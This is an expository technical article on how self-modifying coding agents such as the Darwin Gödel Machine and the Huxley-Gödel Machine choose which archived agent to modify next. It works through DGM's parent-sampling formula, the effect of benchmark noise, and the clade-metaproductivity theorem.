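# Choosing Which Self-Modified Agents to Expand, and Why Benchmark Scores Poorly Predict Their Descendants

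## The decision: a growing tree of agents and a limited budget

A self-modifying coding agent is a program that writes software and can also rewrite its own source code. Like any coding agent, it combines a large language model with a scaffold, the surrounding program that lets the model read, write and run code. The scaffold consists of prompts, tools and a workflow. In the systems discussed here, the model's weights stay fixed and only the scaffold changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates this approach from retraining the model and describes it as typically faster and easier to reverse.

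In earlier systems for designing agents automatically, a fixed "meta-agent" wrote new agents, which only solved tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces the move to systems in which one agent does both jobs, so that a better agent may also make better changes in the next round. The most relevant of these here are the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), both from 2025, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), published in 2026. All three store the agents they produce and need a rule for choosing which stored agent to modify next.

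### One self-modification step

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the system picks an agent, the parent, and takes the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed. It gives a separate reasoning model (OpenAI's o1) this log, the parent's code, the fix the parent attempted, and the tests that the fix failed. The reasoning model proposes several improvements, picks one, and writes it up as a GitHub issue, which is a request for a repair or a new feature. It is instructed to propose something that would help on any code repository, rather than a patch for the one failed task. The parent then works on the issue as it would on any other, except that it edits its own repository. The edited copy is a new agent, the child. The system tests the child on benchmark tasks and keeps it if it runs and can still edit code.

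In DGM's main run, only 51.3 percent of the new agents passed that last check and could still edit a codebase. The changes that helped were mostly mundane. DGM's first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, and its descendants gained commands for viewing a range of lines and replacing a single string. Other changes made agents attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

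In SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the chosen agent diagnoses itself. It is instructed to look through the earlier agents and their results, find an improvement to itself, and implement it, which can take about an hour.

### From single steps to a tree

A child can later become a parent, and a parent can have several children, so repeated steps produce a tree with the starting agent at the root and every other agent attached to its parent. The stored tree is called the archive. Each child starts with all of its parent's code plus one change, so each branch accumulates its own edits, good and bad.

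Growing the tree costs money through expansion, in which an agent modifies itself to add a child, and evaluation, which runs an agent on benchmark tasks and records passes and failures. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on 60 tasks at about $350 with the model they used, and the cost of a whole run, with 80 modification attempts over two weeks, at about $22,000. SICA's 15 iterations cost about $7,000. Cheaper models lower these costs, but the trade-off remains. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a system that tests every possible modification can use up its budget before it reaches the useful branches.

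Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, break the problem into three decisions, which recur until the budget is gone:

- whether to make a new agent or run another test on an existing one;
- which agent to expand, if the system makes a new one;
- which agent to test, if it runs a test.

SICA and DGM decide only which parent to expand. They test each child as soon as they make it, then make the next. Wang and colleagues object that this routine keeps testing a child that has failed nine tasks in a row, while an older agent with some successes gets no tests. HGM makes all three decisions anew as results come in. Here, "selection rule" means the second decision, the choice of which agent to expand.

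The search exists to deliver one agent. When the budget runs out, the system picks a single agent from the tree, and only that agent's quality counts. In the notation of Wang and colleagues the objective is

J(π) = E[U(a_final)]

where π is the whole procedure for making the decisions, a_final is the agent it returns, U is the share of benchmark tasks that this agent solves, and E is the average over the luck of the search. This objective gives no credit for a high average across the tree, or for a good score halfway through. A bad agent costs the budget that went into it and nothing more. It follows that the top scorer is not automatically the right agent to expand. If its children all come out worse, expanding it was a waste, and a mediocre agent two edits away from a breakthrough would have been the better choice.

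### The benchmarks and their noise

Nobody can observe U exactly during a search. The systems estimate it from two public benchmarks.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the benchmark consists of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. Software developers screened the issues for clarity and fairness. The agent sees the issue and the code, and its edit counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An audit of 138 difficult tasks found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 59.4 percent of them, and frontier models had seen some of the solutions in training.

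Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes Polyglot as 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The public leaderboard shows the model the test results from its first attempt and allows a second, whereas DGM and HGM allow one attempt and never show the results.

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified matter less for a search than for a leaderboard, because a search compares scaffolds around the same model. But a task that the model solves from memory, or one with an impossible test, still gives nearly every agent the same result, so it does little to tell agents apart.

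Chance is the larger problem. If an agent's long-run pass rate is p and the system tests it on n tasks, the standard error of the measured pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent near 50 percent and 60 tasks, that is about 6 points, so roughly one measurement in three will be off by more than that. With 10 tasks the standard error is 16 points, and with all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified it is about 2. Wang and colleagues gave each system 800 test runs in their main comparison. That is enough to test 13 agents on 60 tasks each, or 80 agents on 10 tasks each, but a score from 10 tasks is close to useless on its own.

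DGM deals with this by testing agents in stages. On SWE-bench, it tests a new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the agent can still edit code, and on another 140 if the agent has solved over 40 percent and ranks among the top two in the archive.

The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn at random, which is not quite true. When every agent faces the same 60 tasks, scores vary between runs by somewhat less than 6 points, because some tasks are almost always solvable and others almost never. But the fixed set also introduces a bias. DGM's first 60 SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the 12 repositories (35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx), and HGM's 60-task set derives from the same two stages. Repeating the tests would not reveal that an agent is good at Django and poor elsewhere.

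### Two simple rules

The simplest selection rule is to always modify the latest agent. The tree then becomes a chain, and the system cannot return to an earlier agent. A harmful edit stays in the code of every later agent unless one of them repairs it, and that agent has to make the repair while impaired by the edit. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule as a control, except that the system discarded any child that could no longer edit code. The control's score rose from 20.0 to 23.0 percent on SWE-bench, and it started and ended at 14.0 percent on Polyglot. The full DGM, which favors high-scoring agents with few children when it samples parents, reached 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and 38.0 percent on Polyglot.

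SICA's rule is greedy: the best agent so far makes the next modification. This does offer a way back. At SICA's thirteenth iteration the pass rate on its 50 SWE-bench tasks fell from 44 to 27 percent, and the new agent was also slower and more expensive than the one before. A best-so-far rule passes over such an agent, and the next one reached 53 percent. (With 50 tasks the standard error is about 7 points, so some of that swing is probably luck.)

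"Best" in SICA does not mean best at coding alone. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300)

with cost in dollars and time in seconds per problem, each capped so that its term cannot fall below zero, and they halve the result for a problem on which the agent runs out of time. Under these weights, cutting the average time from 120 seconds to 60 is worth as much as solving another 10 percent of the tasks. That is a reasonable way to rank finished products. Whether a faster agent is also a better author of the next agent is less obvious.

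Greedy choice is vulnerable to noise because it picks the agent with the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose ten agents all have a true pass rate of 50 percent and the system tests each on 60 tasks. The highest of the ten scores will average about 60 percent. A greedy rule that tests each agent once and relies on that score will keep expanding the lucky agent until another one beats its inflated score.

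Even if scores had no noise, a greedy rule would never expand a child that scores below its parent, because that child cannot be the best agent in the archive. The best agent from DGM's SWE-bench run descends from two agents that scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A greedy rule would have ended that lineage at the first of these two agents. It might have found an equally good lineage instead, but one family tree isn't enough to tell.

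Zhang and colleagues also tested the greedy rule by substituting it for DGM's own. The greedy version reached 39.7 percent on SWE-bench and 30.0 percent on Polyglot, while DGM reached 50.0 and 38.0 percent. Chance could easily explain the Polyglot gap, since the greedy version solved 15 of 50 tasks and DGM solved 19. The SWE-bench gap is less likely to be due to chance, though the paper gives only a single score for the greedy version.

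Robeyns and colleagues also noticed that early feature ideas in their runs heavily influenced later ones. A poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often made the suggestions that followed worse. Their agents read the whole archive before proposing a change, so the selection rule is not the only cause. But a rule that keeps selecting the same agent does little to reduce this influence.

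### From proofs to test scores

The name "Gödel machine" comes from a design that relied on proofs rather than test scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that contains a formal account of its own code, its hardware, its knowledge of its environment, and a utility function to maximise. It searches for proofs and rewrites itself only once it has proved that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The rule is not greedy, because leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. However, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and for an agent built around a language model, that means practically all of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new testing tool, which may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the model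 was trained and what the task is. No one knows how to derive the outcome from axioms, so DGM makes the change and tests it on the benchmark.

Schmidhuber's proof concerns the whole future, including all later rewrites, but the benchmark score that replaces it measures only what an agent can do today. Using the score to choose parents therefore depends on what Zhang and colleagues call a "key assumption", that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify.

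The assumption is plausible because self-modification is itself a coding task. In DGM, the parent receives the proposed improvement to itself as a GitHub issue, the same format as a SWE-bench task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that a change that helps an agent inspect a repository may help it with both ordinary issues and its own code. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also offers some support. When the original agent, rather than the evolved agents, made every modification, the search reached only 39.0 percent on SWE-bench and 28.0 percent on Polyglot, and the share of children that could still edit code fell from 51.3 to 32.5 percent. This suggests that agents that had improved at coding were, as a group, better at making modifications than the original agent.

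That is weaker than what a selection rule needs, because the rule has to choose among agents already in the archive, which are often only a few points apart. A difference between evolved agents and the original is of little use for predicting whether an agent at 50 percent will have better descendants than one at 45. An agent also influences its descendants both through the code they inherit and through its skill in editing that code, and better code does not always come with better editing skill. For instance, making several attempts at each task may raise the score without making any single edit better. In DGM, the idea for each change comes from o1, so the parent's own skill affects only how well the idea is carried out.

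Wang and colleagues reject the assumption as too greedy. They argue that a high-scoring agent may have unproductive descendants while a lower-scoring agent's descendants eventually do better, so a search should judge an agent by its whole line of descent.

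## Sampling parents by score and number of children

DGM also relies on the benchmark score, but it draws parents at random instead of always taking the top scorer. An agent's chance of being drawn rises with its score and falls with each working child it already has. Zhang and colleagues describe this chance as "roughly proportional" to the score and call the discount for children a "novelty bonus". Both descriptions are imprecise, so anyone who implements the rule from them will get a different rule.

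### The formula

DGM computes a weight for every eligible agent and divides it by the total. For an agent with benchmark score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children, the steps are

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

p = w / (sum of w over all eligible agents)

The first line is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The 0.5 is the score at which s equals one half, and the 10 sets how steeply the curve climbs there. The second line halves the weight after one child and cuts it to a fifth after four. Only children that can still edit code count towards n. Every agent in the archive is eligible unless it has a perfect score.

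DGM draws two parents per round on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, so that several modifications can run in parallel. It draws with replacement, so the same agent can be chosen more than once in a round.

### A worked example

Suppose the archive holds three agents. A scores 0.5 and has four working children, B scores 0.4 and has none, and C scores 0.2 and has none. Their weights are

- A: 0.500 × 1/5 = 0.100
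- B: 0.269 × 1 = 0.269
- C: 0.047 × 1 = 0.047

The total is 0.416, so the chances of being drawn are 24 percent for A, 65 percent for B (the second-best agent) and 11 percent for C.

The next table shows how the chances (in percent, rounded) move as children accumulate.

| Working children of A, B and C | A (score 0.5) | B (score 0.4) | C (score 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 61 | 33 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 44 | 47 | 8 |
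| 4, 0, 0 | 24 | 65 | 11 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 35 | 48 | 17 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 50 | 27 | 24 |

A's ten-point lead over B multiplies its weight by 1.9, but its first child halves that weight, so one child is enough to put A behind B. A's lead over C is much larger, and A would need ten children to fall behind C.

In a real search, each working child also joins the archive with its own weight, which the table leaves out. If B's first child also scores 0.4, it enters with a weight of 0.269 while B drops to 0.134. The child then has a 49 percent chance of being selected, B has 24, A has 18 and C has 9. Together B and its child hold 73 percent, more than the 65 percent that B held alone, so the discount has shifted selection toward the child but not toward other families. In general, an agent with n childless children that all match its score shares with them a total weight of s × (n + 1/(1 + n)), which grows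 with every child. A large family of middling agents can therefore be selected more often than a small family, even though the formula lowers the weight of each parent in it.

### "Proportional" and "novel"

If the weight were proportional to the score, the three agents would have chances of 14, 57 and 29 percent, and C's share would be more than twice what DGM gives it. Compared with proportional weighting, the sigmoid penalizes low scores more and distinguishes much less between high ones. Raising an agent's score from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies its weight by 2.5, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the weight by about 1.5, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 3 percent.

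Some systems do weight agents in true proportion to their scores. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) evolves agents that write proofs for the proof checker Lean, and it multiplies a difficulty-adjusted solve rate by 1/(1 + n). An agent that solves nothing therefore has a weight of zero and can never become a parent, whereas DGM's sigmoid would give it a weight of 0.007. Proportional sampling also barely favors the better agent when scores are close together relative to their size. For example, agents at 0.90 and 0.92 get almost the same chance. *Organon* (2026), a system that searches for solutions to scientific and engineering problems, replaced proportional sampling in most of its runs for this reason.

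The "novelty bonus" counts children and nothing else. Two childless agents that behave identically both get it in full, and a highly unusual agent loses half of it with its first working child. A low count does not promise new ideas either. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed DGM's public logs and found that early in the SWE-bench run the diagnosing model looked at three different failures, for two different parents, and proposed the same change each time, which was to let the editor replace a range of lines instead of a whole file. Spreading the work over two parents did not produce two ideas. (In defence of such repeats, Zhang and colleagues point out that different implementations of one feature can perform very differently, so a second attempt may still pay off.)

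Measuring novelty in the ordinary sense requires comparing how agents behave. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, record which tasks each agent solves and measure the distance between two agents as one minus the cosine similarity of their records. Two agents that each solve 30 tasks are at distance 0 if they solve the same 30, 0.5 if they share 15, and 1 if they share none. An agent's novelty is its average distance to its nearest neighbours, and the selection score combines its performance with the square root of its novelty. This distinguishes agents that DGM would treat as equals. But testing the same agent again would produce a somewhat different record, so some of the measured novelty is due to chance.

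More novelty is not always better, either. In one *Organon* run, the system gave extra weight to candidates whose structure differed from the best candidate's. This bonus directed attempts to other lineages when only the best candidate's lineage was still improving, and the system replaced it with a 2.5-fold weight on the best candidate.

The child count does spread attempts across parents, and there is a decent statistical reason to want that. If a parent's children vary around a common average, each additional child raises the expected best score by less. For a normal distribution, the second child raises it by 0.56 standard deviations and the fifth by only 0.13. The standard deviation of the effects of DGM's edits on SWE-bench, with measurement noise removed, is estimated at about 6.4 points, so a second child adds about 3.6 points to the expected best and a fifth adds less than one. The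 argument assumes that nothing is known about the parent except how often the system has tried it.

### A midpoint that moves

A midpoint of 0.5 suits a benchmark on which agents score around 50 percent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended DGM to tasks outside coding, where the starting agent scored much lower. It scored 0 percent at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, because its answers were in the wrong format, and 6 percent at designing reward functions for a simulated robot.

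They kept the steepness of 10 and the factor 1/(1 + n), but set the midpoint at each iteration to the average of the three highest scores in the archive. Agents with perfect scores stay eligible. They kept this rule fixed in their main experiments but let the agents rewrite it in a side experiment.

In the worked example, the midpoint becomes (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.367. The sigmoid values are 0.791 for A, 0.583 for B and 0.159 for C, and A's four children reduce its weight to 0.158. The chances of selection are now about 18, 65 and 18 percent. B's chance has hardly changed, but A's has fallen and C's has risen, so the two are about equal even though A scores 30 points higher. The lower midpoint puts A on a flatter part of the curve, where a high score adds little extra weight.

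The moving midpoint matters more when all the scores are high. Take three childless agents with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. With the midpoint fixed at 0.5, their chances of being picked are 34, 34 and 32 percent, so the score barely affects the choice and the system mainly favors agents with fewer children. With the moving midpoint, here 0.85, the chances are 49, 33 and 18 percent.

A fixed midpoint still separates low-scoring agents clearly, unlike high-scoring ones, even though their sigmoid values are all tiny. Dividing by the total leaves only the ratios between these values, and at the bottom of the curve each ten-point increase in score multiplies the weight by about 2.6. For agents at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00, the fixed midpoint gives shares of 66, 25 and 9 percent. The moving midpoint gives 49, 33 and 18 percent, the same as for the strong trio, because only the differences between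 scores affect the result. Compared with the fixed midpoint, it therefore favors the best agents more strongly when all scores are high and less strongly when all are low.

The gentler setting, the moving midpoint, helps when one agent suddenly scores far above the rest of a weak archive. Suppose ten agents score zero, one scores 0.5, and none has children. The higher-scoring agent gets 88 percent of the draws with the fixed midpoint and 38 percent with the moving one. In paper review, part of such a jump may come from learning the output format, which is weak evidence that the agent is a good starting point.

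It is unclear whether this improves coding results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report a median Polyglot score of 34.0 percent over five runs with the same number of iterations as DGM, whose main run reached 38.0 percent. These scores don't suggest a benefit, but the two systems also differ in how they decide what to change in an agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the midpoint.

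*RSI-Opt* (2026), which evolves policies for agents that write training algorithms, instead sets the sigmoid's midpoint at the median score of the whole archive. If most agents in the archive are weak, the median will be far below the top scores. With a median of 0.3 and DGM's steepness, agents scoring 0.6 and 0.7 would have sigmoid values of 0.95 and 0.98, so the curve would again barely separate the strongest agents.

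*SePO* (2026), which evolves an agent that writes system prompts, adjusts the steepness instead. Its weight is

exp((score − highest score)/τ) / (1 + n)^0.4

where τ is two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, but at least 0.05. Before the discount for children, the best agent therefore has 4.5 times the weight of the worst, however wide the gap is. When the gap is under 7.5 points the ratio is smaller, which keeps the rule from magnifying differences that may be noise. The exponent of 0.4 also softens the discount, so that four children leave 53 percent of the weight instead of 20. *SePO* scores a child by its gain over its parent, but the formula works with plain scores too. Applied to the three agents of the example, the rules compare as follows, in percent:

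| Rule | A (0.5, four children) | B (0.4, none) | C (0.2, none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 24 | 65 | 11 |
| True proportion with 1/(1 + n) | 14 | 57 | 29 |
| *Hyperagents* | 18 | 65 | 18 |
| *SePO* | 39 | 45 | 16 |

All four favour B. They disagree most about A, the top scorer that has already had several tries.

### Why every agent keeps a chance

The sigmoid and the child factor are always above zero, so any agent in DGM's archive without a perfect score can be the next parent. The argument for keeping low-scoring agents eligible is that two ancestors of DGM's best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents.

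DGM's formula puts such an agent at little disadvantage. Suppose a parent scores 0.4 and its first child scores 0.3. Having a child halves the parent's weight to 0.134, and the child's weight is 0.119. If the parent scores 0.5 and the child 0.4, the child is the more likely choice.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the two dips as temporary losses that the search had to accept to reach better agents. The dips could also be noise. DGM scores each agent on a single round of tests, so a child as good as its parent will often score a little lower by chance. One estimate of the noise in a parent-child comparison is up to 3.3 points, based on a control run whose agents stayed near 20 percent.

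Children also often score lower than their parents. In He's analysis, DGM's edits raised the SWE-bench score by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, about 44 percent of working children score below their parents. A winning lineage with two such drops is therefore not unusual, and a system that rejected every lower-scoring child would discard close to half of the working children it produced. *SePO* comes close to this policy, admitting a child only if its score is at least equal to its parent's, within an allowance for noise.

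Zhang and colleagues say that any path remains feasible "given sufficient compute", but a low-scoring agent's chance of selection is small enough that it may never be picked in a run of 80 modifications. Suppose the archive holds 40 agents with an average weight of 0.1, and 40 draws remain. A childless agent that scored 0.2 has about a 38 percent chance of being picked at least once, while one that scored zero has a chance of between 6 and 7 percent.

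An archive and a rule for choosing parents can produce a steep rise in scores even when edits are useless on average. A simulation repeated DGM's SWE-bench run 2,000 times with edits whose true effect averaged zero. It used DGM's rules for choosing parents and the real run's measured spread of effects, noise and failure rate. The median highest score in the archive was 51 percent, close to the 50 percent that DGM reached. In simulations of the control that always modifies the latest agent, the median was 24 percent, compared with 23 percent in the real run. Because the simulation takes its settings from the same run's logs, it cannot prove that DGM's scores rose this way.

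The same simulation weakens the evidence that DGM's rule beats greedy choice. Nine tenths of the simulated DGM runs ended between 37 and 65 percent, and the greedy version's 39.7 percent falls inside that range. The Polyglot comparison gives stronger evidence for sampling. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so all three runs must have finished at roughly 38 percent or higher. The greedy version scored well below that, at 30.0 percent, though there is only one greedy score.

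### What the formula leaves out

The child factor depends on how many working children an agent has, not on how well they score. If two parents both score 0.4 and have four working children each, they have the same weight, even if one parent's children score around 0.6 and the other's around 0.2. Zhang and colleagues identify agent 24 in the SWE-bench run as a key innovation on which many later agents built. Each working child that agent 24 produced lowered its chance of producing another, regardless of the child's score.

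Four strong children are evidence that a fifth attempt on the same parent might go well, but the formula has no term for this. The success does show up in the children's own scores, so the search can still build on a good family through the children without returning to the parent.

Because n counts only children that can still edit code, a parent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, as if the system had never tried it. This is not rare, since about half of DGM's modification attempts on SWE-bench failed to produce a working agent. A parent therefore loses weight for reliably producing mediocre but working children, but not for producing only broken ones. Counting attempts instead of working children would fix this.

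Parallel work can also send several attempts to the same parent, because a child does not count until the system has built and tested it. In the worked example, B has a 42 percent chance of filling both places in a two-parent round. *Organon* reports a severe case on a programming-contest problem, with a rule that favoured the best parent without children. Six workers started before the system had recorded any child. Five of the first seven attempts went to the same parent, and none of them improved on it. The system then began to count children still in progress, as the Lean proof agents' rule also does.

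The formula also treats a score from 10 tasks the same as one from 200. This matters most on Polyglot, where DGM tests an agent further only if it solves more than four of its first 10 tasks. Most children there never got past that stage, according to He. An agent that solves three of the 10 has a sigmoid value of 0.12, and one that solves four has 0.27, so one lucky task more than doubles the chance of selection. DGM does not retest the agent. A score that is too high does limited damage, because the agent soon collects children, which lower its weight. But an agent with an unluckily low score keeps its low chance of selection for the rest of the run.

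Even an exact score would measure only the agent itself, while selection also depends on how much the agent's children improve on it. In the DGM logs, a ten-point difference between two parents corresponded to a difference of about 6.5 points between their children, so children partly inherit a high score. But He found no sign that better parents gained more from an edit. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the gains directly in four pools of four agents, with every agent producing three children by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent was not the parent with the largest gain in any pool, although a random guess would also miss all four about a third of the time. The paper also checked how often three existing selection rules, including the one from *Hyperagents*, would have picked the parent with the largest gain. The rules averaged 56 and 60 percent in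 the two coding pools and 9 and 18 percent in the two banking pools, compared with 25 percent for a random pick.

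## Defining how good an agent's descendants will be

Testing whether benchmark scores predict how good an agent's descendants will be requires a numerical measure of how good they are. In the HGM paper, Wang and colleagues look at the end of the search. Averaging the gains of an agent's first few children would cover only one generation, and a search with 50 modifications left could produce many more. Wang and colleagues call an agent's capacity to produce better agents its metaproductivity, and they define it once for the whole tree and once for the agent's own line of descent.

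### From the whole tree to one clade

Suppose the archive is a tree T and the system expands agent a. It then follows its procedure π, also called its policy, until the budget runs out, by which time the tree has grown into T_B. The policy includes a scoring rule, Score, that picks the final agent. Global metaproductivity (GMP) is the expected true quality of that agent:

GMP_π(T, a) = E[U(a_final)], where a_final has the highest Score in T_B

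As before, U is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent solves. In reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, a quantity like GMP is called an action value, or Q-value. It is the expected result of taking one action now and following a given policy afterwards. Here the action is choosing agent a. When the tree holds only the starting agent, that agent's GMP is the objective of the whole search, J(π).

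GMP is the right quantity for choosing which agent to expand, but it is a poor measure of the agent itself. If the tree already holds an agent with a true score of 0.60, and the final choice is accurate, then every agent in the tree has a GMP of at least 0.60, no matter how bad its own descendants would be.

Clade metaproductivity (CMP) restricts the final choice to a and its descendants:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[U(a_best)], where a_best has the highest Score in C(T_B, a)

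The clade C(T_B, a) consists of a and all its descendants in the final tree. If Score ranks agents by their true quality, CMP is the expected score of the best agent in the clade.

The word "clade" comes from biology, where it means a common ancestor and all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, and primates form a smaller one inside it. Wang and colleagues take the term from a 1957 article in *Nature* by the biologist Julian Huxley, after whom they named their system. In their *Foreword* to Huxley's book on the modern synthesis of evolutionary theory, Pigliucci and Müller credit him with coining it.

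Wang and colleagues say they use the narrower measure, CMP, mainly because GMP is too broad to work with. They add that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, also considers only the current agent and its descendants. In an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, they explain GMP's breadth differently, saying that modifying an agent can change its parent's prospects by bringing in new information. In SICA, for example, agents read the whole archive, so an idea from one branch can help an agent in another, a benefit that GMP counts but CMP leaves out.

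An agent's clade includes the descendants it already has, so its CMP reflects both what its lineage has achieved and what it may still achieve. If an agent that scores 0.30 has a child that scores 0.60, the parent's CMP is at least 0.60 even if it never produces another good child. The starting agent's clade is the whole tree, so its CMP always equals its GMP.

### A toy case

Take two agents in separate branches. Agent A scores 0.50 and its children never improve on it. Agent B scores 0.40, and each generation of its descendants adds 0.05. Assume that the scores are exact and that all remaining modifications go into one clade, each applied to the newest agent there. The best score in each clade is then:

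| Modifications left | A's clade | B's clade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A has the better clade with one modification left, but B does with four left, so no fixed score can rank them correctly at every stage of a search. DGM's formula has no term for the remaining budget, so it gives an agent with the same score and the same number of children the same weight at the start of a run as at the end.

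The table is misleading for the case with one modification left, where CMP favors A even though expanding A achieves nothing. The system will return A at 0.50 whichever agent it expands, so both agents have a GMP of 0.50. The budget changes the right choice only if A can produce a better child. Suppose A's first child would score 0.52, with no further improvement after that. With one or two modifications left, the system should expand A and finish at 0.52, but with three left it should use them all on B and its descendants and finish at 0.55.

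CMP and GMP can also rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one modification remains and the tree holds a safe agent and a risky one. The safe agent scores 0.50, and its child will certainly score 0.51. The risky agent scores 0.30, and its child has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 0.80 and otherwise scores 0.30 as well. The values are

- CMP: 0.51 for the safe agent, and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.35 for the risky one;
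- GMP: 0.51 for the safe agent, and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.53 for the risky one.

Expanding the risky agent is worthwhile because, if it fails, the system can still return the safe agent, which scores 0.50. CMP does not account for this fallback because the safe agent is outside the risky agent's clade. So even when CMP is known exactly, choosing the agent with the highest CMP is not always best for a search that keeps its whole archive.

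### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues justify CMP with a theorem: access to a CMP oracle is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine. An oracle here is an imaginary device that returns the exact CMP of any agent. The theorem rests on six assumptions, two of which (the known utility and the known budget) the paper spells out only in its appendix:

- Only the final agent counts, and nothing earns a reward before the end.
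- Trials are repeatable, so the expected result of an agent on a task does not depend on when the test happens or what came before it.
- The machine has full knowledge of the utility function.
- The budget is finite and known.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

These make the problem much easier than the one the original Gödel machine faced. That machine had a single life, its environment could change while it searched for a proof, and time it spent on proofs was time it could have spent earning reward.

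*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works on agent scaffolds and self-evolution, restates the theorem as holding "under reasonable assumptions". Some of these assumptions are reasonable, since benchmarks reset the test environment between runs and a search for a coding agent is meant to deliver one final agent. The assumption that the utility is fully known is harder to justify. A system that knew every agent's true score would have no reason to test anything, so the proof excludes testing from the possible actions. HGM's experiments, however, depend on testing and limit the number of test runs.

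### How the proof works

The proof replaces the tree search with a simpler process in which the system sees only one parent, that parent's newest child, and the remaining budget.

1. The system accepts or rejects the child. If it accepts, the child becomes the next parent. If it rejects, the old parent stays.
2. The resulting parent modifies itself, which produces a new child and uses up one unit of budget.
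3. When the budget reaches zero, the system returns either the last parent or the last child. It cannot return any other agent.
4. Suppose the system has just chosen agent a as the next parent. Every later parent is then a or one of its descendants, and so is every later child. The agent returned at the end must therefore belong to a's clade.
5. The scoring rule gives a score of 1 to the agent that the system returns and 0 to all others. Choosing the top scorer in a's clade is then the same as choosing between the last parent and the last child.
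6. CMP is therefore the expected utility of the returned agent, given that the system chooses a now and follows π afterwards. That is the definition of the action value:

CMP_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a)

where s stands for the current tree, parent, child and budget. The system can now compare the CMP of the parent with that of the child and take the higher, keeping the parent in a tie. Wang and colleagues treat this comparison as a substitute for the Gödel machine's proof that one option is better.

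The equation in step 6 depends on rejected agents being permanently discarded. If the safe agent is the parent in this process and the risky agent is its child, accepting the child means giving up the parent. The system must then choose between 0.35 and 0.51, and CMP gives the right answer. CMP gives the wrong answer in an archive because the safe agent stays available.

The proof connects the parent-and-child process to tree search in only one direction. Any policy for the parent-and-child process can also run on a full tree by ignoring every agent except the current two, but a policy that returns to an old branch has no equivalent in the parent-and-child process. A tree search that makes good use of its archive may therefore do better than one that reproduces the theorem's Gödel machine.

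### An oracle for which policy?

CMP has the subscript π because an agent's descendants depend on the policy π, which determines what the system does next. Even a promising agent has a low CMP under a policy that will never expand its children.

In the toy case, the parent A scores 0.50, its newest child B scores 0.40, and four modifications remain. Suppose that none of A's other children would beat A, and let π be the policy of rejecting every child. If the system accepts B and then follows π, B remains the parent, its children score 0.45, and the search ends at 0.45. If the system rejects B, the search ends at 0.50. A system guided by a perfect oracle for π will therefore keep A, even though accepting B and each child after it would lead to 0.60.

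In reinforcement learning, choosing the action with the highest value under some policy gives a new policy that is at least as good as the old one, but one round rarely gives the best possible policy. Finding the best policy usually requires computing the new policy's values, improving it again, and repeating until nothing changes. With a finite budget, one can also compute the best choice directly, first with one modification left, then with two, and so on.

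Wang and colleagues close the proof with an argument for optimality. They point out that the Gödel machine chooses the action that maximizes "its own" action value, and conclude that it is optimal by the Bellman optimality equation. For a process whose only reward comes at the end, that equation is

Q*(s, a) = E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the situation after the action and a′ is any choice available there. The best value of an action today is the expected value of the best action tomorrow. If a policy picks the highest of its own action values in every situation, and also makes the best final choice, its values satisfy the equation and it is optimal.

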